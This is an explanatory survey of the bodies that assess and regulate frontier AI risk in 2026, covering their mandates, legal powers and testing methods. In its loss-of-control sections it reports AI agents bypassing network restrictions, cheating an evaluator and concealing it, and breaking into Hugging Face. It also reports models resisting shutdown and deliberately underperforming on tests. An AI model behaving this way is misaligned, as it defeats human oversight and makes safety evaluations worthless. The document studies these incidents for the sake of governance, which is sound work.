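# Public bodies that assess and govern frontier AI risk: their mandates, powers and limits in 2026

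## Frontier AI risks and the powers a public body can have

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments and international organisations have set up bodies to study these models, test them or regulate the companies that build them. They are concerned that the models could help people carry out mass-casualty attacks or large cyberattacks, and that humans could lose control of the models. Some of these bodies can only write reports, others can test a model if its developer agrees, and a few can fine a company or order a model off the market.

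### Frontier models and agents

A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, from translation to programming. Its developer trains it on large amounts of text, code and images. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, which the developer either keeps on its own servers or publishes for anyone to download. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines an AI agent roughly as a system, usually built around such a model, that can plan and act towards a goal with the tools it has. An agent can browse the web, run code, operate a whole computer and direct other agents.

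In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The report reproduces measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, which show that the doubling has been almost 50% faster since October 2024. Agents can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's dangerous advice does harm only if somebody follows it. The panel concluded that institutions built to oversee static models are not suited to agents.

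Few organisations build frontier models. By the panel's figures, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and institutions in the United States produced 59 models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. Most governments therefore worry about products whose makers are subject to another country's laws.

### Cyberattack, weapons and loss of control

Frontier models have become good at finding software errors, including some that let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. In tests in spring 2026, a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash a machine remotely by sending two malformed packets of data. Defenders benefit from the same skill. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported 423 security fixes in the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared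 with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use general-purpose AI. Much of the debate over testing before release is about how long defenders should have a new model before everyone else does.

The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that AI could reduce the expertise needed to make them. Growing a dangerous pathogen takes more than a recipe, because experiments fail and a novice usually cannot tell why. A model that could examine each failed step and suggest a correction would supply some of the training the novice lacks. The UN panel judges that AI is progressively lowering the expertise such work requires, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. This is partly for legal reasons.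 According to the safety report, as quoted by ASIS International, researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish what they find, may inadvertently breach national security laws or the weapons conventions, and much of the relevant data is classified. A government laboratory can run such tests in secret, but the public must then take the results largely on trust.

Loss of control is the hardest of these risks to assess. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term for cases where people cannot reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. Its example is a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July 2026, agents in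 OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator and attempted to conceal this, and they broke into some systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. They took each step without a person telling them to. The panel did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be.

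Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of alignment, meaning a mismatch between a system's goals and what people intended. In their view, this sidelined ordinary corporate liability. The two sides are closer than the title suggests, since the panel also named neglected cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson. But their disagreement affects which powers a public body needs. If carelessness was the main cause, a legal duty to take precautions, with fines for neglect, would address much of the problem. If training itself gives agents goals that nobody intended, even a careful company could have the same problem, and a public body would need to examine the model and perhaps stop its use.

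### The powers, from weakest to strongest

The powers a public body can have, from weakest to strongest, are to publish an assessment, test a model with the developer's consent, demand information, require safeguards, impose a fine, and block or withdraw a model.

A public body doesn't need permission to publish a report. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts wrote its second edition, which appeared on 3 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Such a report may change what ministers believe, but it doesn't require anyone to act.

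When developers consent to testing, officials can gather their own evidence. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But because the testing depends on consent, the developer can influence which model the testers see, how early they see it and how deeply they may examine it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform below their real ability. Reading a model's internal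 activity for signs of dishonesty is a promising check, but outside testers can do this with a closed model only if the developer grants deeper access than usual.

A power to demand information can oblige developers to disclose documents, test results or reports of accidents. Under EU law, for instance, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents. The power covers only what the company has recorded or noticed, and it does not in itself make a product safer.

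Requiring safeguards changes the product, or at least how a company handles it. Many developers already have a safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they do when a model has them. Only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a formal requirement, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A law that does this has to define which models it covers, often by the amount of computation used to train them, and who sets the standard. A legislature can specify the precautions itself, or it can require a company to publish a framework and follow it. The second approach is easier to write and update, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as safe enough.

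An authority can fine a company only after a violation, which it must first find and prove. The fine can also be too small to matter to a large company. According to the UN panel's report, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about eleven minutes of revenue. Penalties that rise with a company's turnover, rather than being capped at a fixed amount, avoid this problem.

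The power to block or withdraw a model is the strongest because an authority can use it before the harm occurs. The European Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China both hold such powers. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, once people have downloaded it. A ban on release also does not cover a model that its developer is still training or testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at OpenAI at the time, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them.

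The public bodies with strong legal powers are not always the ones with technical skill. The British and American testing centres employ people who can spend weeks probing a frontier model, but neither centre can issue fines. A US state attorney general may be able to sue a developer for penalties without employing anyone who could run such tests.

### What the powers rest on

How long a power lasts, and whether a developer can ignore it, depends on its legal basis.

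A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, binds companies as well as officials, and a developer that refuses to comply can end up in court. An incoming government may enforce it weakly but cannot repeal it without a vote. EU regulations such as the AI Act have similar standing and apply directly in every member state. Statutes can still lose their force. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and a bipartisan draft in Congress, released around the start of June 2026, would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

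President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. A later president could also revoke the order, as the Trump administration did with President Biden's AI order on its first day in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*).

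Many testing bodies have an even weaker legal basis, the decision of a minister or department head. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new centre as "pro-innovation, pro-science". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after federal documents had begun to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relying on a report in The Information, described an administration plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office,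 according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). None of these steps to change the centre's name or chain of command required an act of Congress.

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI with resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. No single government can revoke the resolution, so an election in Washington or London does not change the panel's mandate. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind companies, and developers have no obligation to give the panel documents or access to their models. The resolution also limits the panel to the non-military domain, which excludes state weapons programmes.

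A voluntary commitment is a promise by a developer, sometimes made in a signed agreement with a public body. It does not lapse when a government falls, but it lasts only as long as the developer wants. Governments can also reopen such agreements, as the Commerce Department did when it renegotiated the centre's earlier ones to fit the Secretary's directives. Voluntary instruments make up much of the field. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, both binding and voluntary, and found that they were concentrated at the corporate level and that their real-world effects were rarely measured.

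### Four questions for any such body

Because a public body's official title reveals little about what it can do, it helps to ask what information the body receives, what it does with that information, what it produces, and where its power ends.

The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It reviews possible options without recommending any. The panel's power is limited to assessing such material and publishing the resulting document.

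CAISSI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the centre will focus on, and does not mention loss of control. The centre publishes some assessments, such as one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It needs the developer's consent to test closed models, but can download and test open-weight models without asking.

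Governments do not always publish what they produce. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The table lists the main bodies as of December 2026. If a body existed before it had a role in AI, the founding act listed is the one that gave it that role.

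| Body | Founding act | Risks covered | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN) | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | AI risks in general, non-military only | Publish an assessment |
| International AI Safety Report | Agreement at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Risks of general-purpose AI | Publish an assessment |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision, 2023 | Cyber, biological and chemical, loss of control | Test with consent |
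| CAISSI (US Commerce Department) | Departmental decision, 2023; reorganised 2025 | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Test with consent |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Executive order, 2026 | Cyber | Test with consent |
| California and New York authorities | State statutes, 2025 | Catastrophic risk, as each law defines it | Seek fines |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | EU AI Act, 2024 | Systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm | Fine; restrict or withdraw a model |
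| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules on generative AI services, 2023 | Mainly illegal content and public order | Suspend a service |

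## International scientific assessments of AI risk

Governments receive regular expert assessments of AI risk from two sources, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report. Both judge what published research and company disclosures support, and neither tests models. They cannot compel anyone to act, so their assessments matter only if governments trust them. That trust depends a good deal on who chose the experts and who can change the text.

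### The UN panel's mandate, members and money

UN member states agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The UN General Assembly set the panel's terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote in August 2025. Under the resolution, the panel issues one summary report a year, and thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. It works from existing research, and its summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can write that a certain kind of safeguard often fails, or describe how aviation regulators handle accidents, but it cannot tell governments to pass a particular law.

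The Secretary-General runs an open call for members and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. He must consider expertise and geographical and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and panel members must continue to do so. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The United States, China and Germany have two each. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

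The United States objected to the panel once it had members, although no country had forced a vote on the resolution. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. She wanted the UN to keep to its core missions, such as peace and security.

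Governments had also argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members have their main job at a US technology company.

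According to Oweke, governments were also unwilling to let the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the panel's secretariat, and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. But the office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings.

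The resolution gave the panel no new budget, so the UN supports it from existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations may also make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. In the panel's first report, its secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. The resolution requires the panel's experts to disclose conflicts of interest. For donors, it requires the UN only to publish their contributions, which lets outsiders notice a conflict but does not prevent one.

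### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and first met in person in Madrid in April. After more than 60 online meetings, it published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that receives its work.

To assess capabilities, the panel relied heavily on benchmarks, which are standardised tests. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. In cybersecurity, the best models reproduced 83.1% of the known software flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The panel also cited a report that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their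 new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, since better models would help to build their successors.

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability if it saw the answers during training. They can also understate it, because once several models score almost perfectly, the test can no longer show which is more capable. The panel acknowledged both problems. Its figures are good evidence that progress has been fast but weaker evidence of what a model would do in an actual attack or laboratory.

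The panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading humans or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities, and reports that researchers increasingly observe it in practice. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The most direct consequence for public bodies is that a model may deliberately underperform in a test, so that its developer releases it with weaker safeguards than it needs. The panel notes that a model could do this on a person's instructions or of its own accord.

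The panel was more cautious about catastrophic harm. It wrote that the gap between improving capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", for example if novices misuse AI in biotechnology or if people lose control of autonomous systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio warned at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee proves little by itself, because scientists cannot guarantee the safety of most technologies. It is more worrying here because the panel also found accumulating evidence that AI agents already violate instructions.

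The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not attach graded confidence levels to its findings. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. A reader of the AI panel's report cannot tell whether "may" means one chance in three or one in a thousand. The AI panel described the text as a "broad consensus" and did not expect each member to endorse every point. It also gave examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs, the use of chemical and biological technologies by terrorists and other private actors, and whether existing governance instruments work. Loss of control is not among these examples, but that does not mean the panel considers the question settled.

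The rule against prescription was fairly loose in practice. The panel wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and it called a UN-based platform for talks with developers "one promising option". A government official could reasonably read all of these as advice. The panel left out the detail that a legislator would need, such as which models a law should cover or how large a fine should be. Secretary-General António Guterres was blunter at the launch, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

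Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's neutral tone. The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that broadly "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that, compared with earlier OECD and EU definitions, this wording obscures the people who design and train the systems, and that policies based on it will overlook them too. He concedes that the panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm. The panel also wrote that private companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. His objection is therefore stronger against the definition than against the analysis, but the definition still matters because lawmakers often copy definitions.

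### The September brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Bengio summarised the brief's argument in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

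The argument is useful because it gives a company or regulator three places to intervene: the agent's goal, its capability and its environment. An agent with a harmful goal can do little if it lacks the skill to get past a barrier, and a skilled agent can do little in an environment it cannot leave. Better network security addresses the environment. Outside testers can measure capability but cannot reduce it. The goal is the hardest to deal with because it comes from training. The brief explains two ways training can go wrong. In reward hacking, an agent scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself.

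Tucker and colleagues dispute the first condition, arguing that the system did what its makers had built it to do. They say the developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. They also object that the panel inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, which they consider only a plausible continuation of the training data and the context. They cite the panel's statement that agents, for the benefit of the group, "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

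The panel had anticipated part of this criticism. It used "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable, goal-directed behaviour, with no claim about humanlike minds. On that definition, the agents' actions are enough to establish a misaligned goal, whatever their written reasoning means. The critics have a point about talk of willing sacrifice, which goes beyond the definition. But their own explanation is only partly reassuring, because if harmful shortcuts are the logical result of a fixed goal and weak rules, other companies' agents could behave the same way.

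The panel declined to predict whether a severe loss of control will occur. Some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and the panel wrote that "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". It also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Tucker and colleagues think this position only appears neutral, because it still serves to justify concern. Yet it counts against confident forecasts of disaster as much as against confident dismissals. It also gives governments no way to compare this risk with others that must be funded from the same budget.

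The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed methods from other fields, including aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, instead of making recommendations. These methods included incident reporting and layers of independent safeguards. The panel argued that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a reason for sharing reports across borders. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, cautioned that these practices may not be enough as AI agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

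The panel produced the brief quickly, partly because it went through less checking. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

### The International AI Safety Report

Thirty countries and representatives of the EU and the UN agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to commission the older of the two assessments, and Bengio became its chair. Bengio names the IPCC as its inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

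Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hosted the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. The interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), made its authors responsible for synthesising existing research and gave the chair ultimate responsibility for the text. According to DSIT, the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in France. Its 100 authors included representatives nominated by 33 countries and several intergovernmental organisations. Nominating an expert shows that a government considers the exercise worthwhile, but does not commit that government to the findings. The project has since moved to its own website, where it publishes updates and new editions.

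The UN panel cited the second edition, of February 2026, for several of its own findings. These include that new training methods and more computation when a model answers continue to drive progress, and that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had predicted. The panel also relied on it for the judgement that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), when Bengio was asked at a session on the report on 20 February what had changed since the first edition, he pointed to the rapid rise of agents that work for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, which reduces human oversight.

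### Independence, speed and readers

The table compares the two assessments with the IPCC, which served as a model for AI assessments.

| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints | About 100 experts, some of them government nominees | Scientists, under a leadership that governments appoint |
| Final say over the text | The members, by broad consensus | The chair | Experts for the full reports; governments approve the summaries |
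| Pace | One report a year, plus briefs | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Six to seven years per cycle |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, non-military only | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Climate change |

Governments cannot veto the findings of either AI assessment. The safety report depends more on one person's judgement, because its chair is responsible for the whole text. The UN panel must agree on wording that its members, who include people from the United States, China, Russia and technology companies, can broadly accept. This guards against one person's bias but may also encourage vague wording, perhaps including the ungraded "may".

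The UN panel published its first report four months after its first meeting, and its September brief appeared while governments were still arguing about the incident. The safety report took longer, with more than a year between the Bletchley summit and its first full edition, although an interim version came out in the meantime. However, the quality of a fast synthesis is limited by the research it draws on, and the UN panel could use two existing editions of the safety report.

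The two also suit different readers. The safety report grew out of summits whose participants already had some expertise, and the director of the UK AI Security Institute and Singapore's digital minister discussed it at the February session. The UN panel writes for every member state and published its executive summary in all six UN languages. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Officials in those countries may have no other assessment that their own government helped to commission. But the panel's mandate is so broad that they will find catastrophic risk alongside chapters on farming, schools, jobs and minority languages.

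Bengio has a leading role in both the UN panel and the safety report, so when they reach the same conclusion, their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, particularly where the panel cites the safety report as its source. His influence is limited because he is one of two co-chairs on a panel of 40 and cannot issue its reports alone. The overlap also helped the new panel, which did not have to start from nothing. A government that wanted a second opinion on the risk of losing control of AI would still do better to consult experts outside both groups.

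### Evidence that may come too late

Both groups warn of what the UN panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may lose the chance to prevent harm. The panel cites the safety report for the idea.

Part of the problem is that researchers need months to design, run and publish a study, and by then developers have released better models. The panel reported, for example, that AI agents outperformed human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. It added that models had improved since those tests, so the results were a lower bound on current performance. A legislature that bases rules on a published assessment is therefore relying on findings about models that companies may already have replaced.

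Faster research would reduce the delay, but it would not help with harms that nobody has seen yet, because the clearest proof that a severe loss of control is possible would be an actual occurrence. Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence.

In February 2026, Bengio named agents with credentials and internet access as a key emerging risk. The warning rested largely on laboratory studies and on reasoning about what agents might do. If a government had imposed strict security rules on AI testing in March, many companies could plausibly have called the evidence speculative. Agents at OpenAI began to bypass network restrictions in May, and in September the panel could cite a real case.

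The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and discusses several ways to produce evidence earlier. Testers can place models in realistic environments instead of giving them quiz questions, but this costs more and few organisations have paid for it. Researchers can look for signs of hidden behaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this works only if that reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. Developers can also monitor models after release and report incidents, but they have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting users' privacy, and they cannot see what happens to a model after people download it.

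Governments still have to decide what to do in the meantime. One way is to compare the mistake of regulating unnecessarily with the mistake of regulating too late. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. This comparison favours early action, but it leaves out the benefits lost by delaying useful systems. For example, the panel reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness. That system was task-specific, however, so a rule for frontier models need not affect it.

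Tucker and colleagues argue that governments need not settle the dispute over catastrophic risk before acting, because liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient reason to act. This is persuasive for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, where the company and the victim are identifiable, but less so for the worst cases. In its brief, the panel pointed out that courts would struggle to establish causation and to decide what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. A company that expects to go bankrupt after a catastrophe has little reason to fear a larger claim for damages.

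### How far the climate comparison goes

Like the IPCC, the two AI groups synthesise existing research for governments and leave policy decisions to politicians. Oweke places the UN panel in the same lineage as the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart. He argues that any such body needs political legitimacy, which governments grant when it responds to their priorities, and scientific credibility, which requires freedom to publish findings that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages its credibility, and complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

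One objection to the UN panel is that politicians chose its scientists. The Secretary-General drew up the list with geographical balance in mind, and governments approved it in the General Assembly. This process can exclude a better-qualified candidate because two people from the same country already have seats, and sceptics may suspect that some members got their places through a foreign ministry. The counterargument is that governments are more likely to accept findings from experts they helped appoint. Other countries could easily ignore a report by self-selected researchers, most of them from the few countries that build frontier models.

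The IPCC example only partly supports that reply, because governments there do much more than appoint people. They also help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it later. The UN panel's members need no such approval, so the General Assembly's influence largely ends once it has appointed them. This gives the panel more freedom than the IPCC has over its summaries, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings.

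The US government rejected the panel's role even though two Americans sit on it, so appointment alone does not secure acceptance. US acceptance matters most because the country's companies and institutions produce more notable AI models than those of any other country. The argument that appointment brings acceptance is stronger for the many states that build no frontier models and lack staff to assess them. Those states can use the panel's findings in negotiations and purchasing decisions, but they have little direct power over developers.

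Copying the IPCC more closely would create other problems. A full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, so an AI assessment on that schedule would describe models that were several generations old. Oweke notes that the approval of IPCC reports has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised. AI researchers study commercial products that change every few months, often with only the access that the makers allow, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission and the physics stays the same between reports.

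The UN panel lacks settled procedures, which it could borrow from the IPCC without slowing down much. The IPCC's member governments decide its rules on conflicts of interest, preparing reports and reaching decisions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on comparable principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. Clear published rules would help the panel answer complaints about its donors and members who work for technology companies. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly may then reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its eighty-second session, which opens that September.

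## Model testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests, sometimes on models that have not yet been released to the public, whereas the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report depend on tests that other people run. The institute has no legal power over the companies that supply the models. In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing new models with the institute before release, and testing resumed only after the US reversed its position.

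### Origin, money and legal basis

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year of the Bletchley Park summit. Most of its staff were technical experts, and its mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its name and priorities without a vote in Parliament.

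The UK AI Security Institute took its present name in 2025 and moved closer to the security services. A government statement on the UK Parliament website listed its partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security. The statement also announced a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. The institute continued to work on loss of control over AI, the main subject of a letter it sent to the Prime Minister in November 2026.

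The government announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Although the credits don't go to the institute, the government is accepting large gifts from two companies whose models the institute tests.

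The institute has no statutory powers. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie wants the government to keep that promise (*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). In September the government declined to back a backbencher's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't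 back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government still has to pass, comes closest to creating a new legal power. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments on loss of control, including the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the effect would depend on which organisations the duty covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident. Even a broad duty would apply after something had gone wrong and would not entitle the institute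 to examine a model beforehand.

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in 2026, announced further plans, asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement gave the institute more work, including on new international standards for discussion, but no power to compel companies to cooperate.

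### How an evaluation proceeds

An evaluation of a closed model begins with the developer's agreement. OpenAI let the institute test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 with its cyber safeguards switched off, a version ordinary customers can't buy. When these safeguards, which are meant to stop the model from helping with attacks, are on, testers may not be able to tell whether it failed a task because it lacked the skill or because it refused. Switching them off gives a better estimate of what the model could do for an attacker who got round the safeguards or stole the weights.

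The institute measures capability at several levels. In cyber security, the simplest tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to reveal a hidden piece of text. The institute grades these by the human expertise they require. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, solved about 95% of the tasks meant for technical people without security training, about 85% at apprentice level and 73% at expert level, according to The Decoder. A high score on separate exercises doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long series of steps by itself.

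Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how the institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well as running the model through benchmarks and cyber ranges. A capability test indicates how much harm a model could help to cause, while a safeguard test indicates how hard it is to get that help from the released version. A government needs both to judge a release, because a very capable model with strong protections may be less dangerous to the public than a weaker model with none.

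Developers and parts of government can learn the results before the public does. Narayan described the testing as a way to inform both developers and the wider world about emerging risks, and the institute works with the NCSC on its ranges. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after the institute's tests ended, which left little time to change a safeguard in response to a bad result. The institute published its findings on 1 December, roughly two weeks after the launch, as a blog post and a technical report. Until then, as far as this test was concerned, members of the public who used the model had only OpenAI's account of its cyber abilities.

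If a developer disagrees with a finding, the institute can argue, warn ministers or publish. It cannot delay the release or order a fix, and no regulator can do so on its behalf. The developer can also refuse access to its next model. The December report does not show what happens in such a disagreement, because the institute and OpenAI agreed on the result.

### The Zero Energy test

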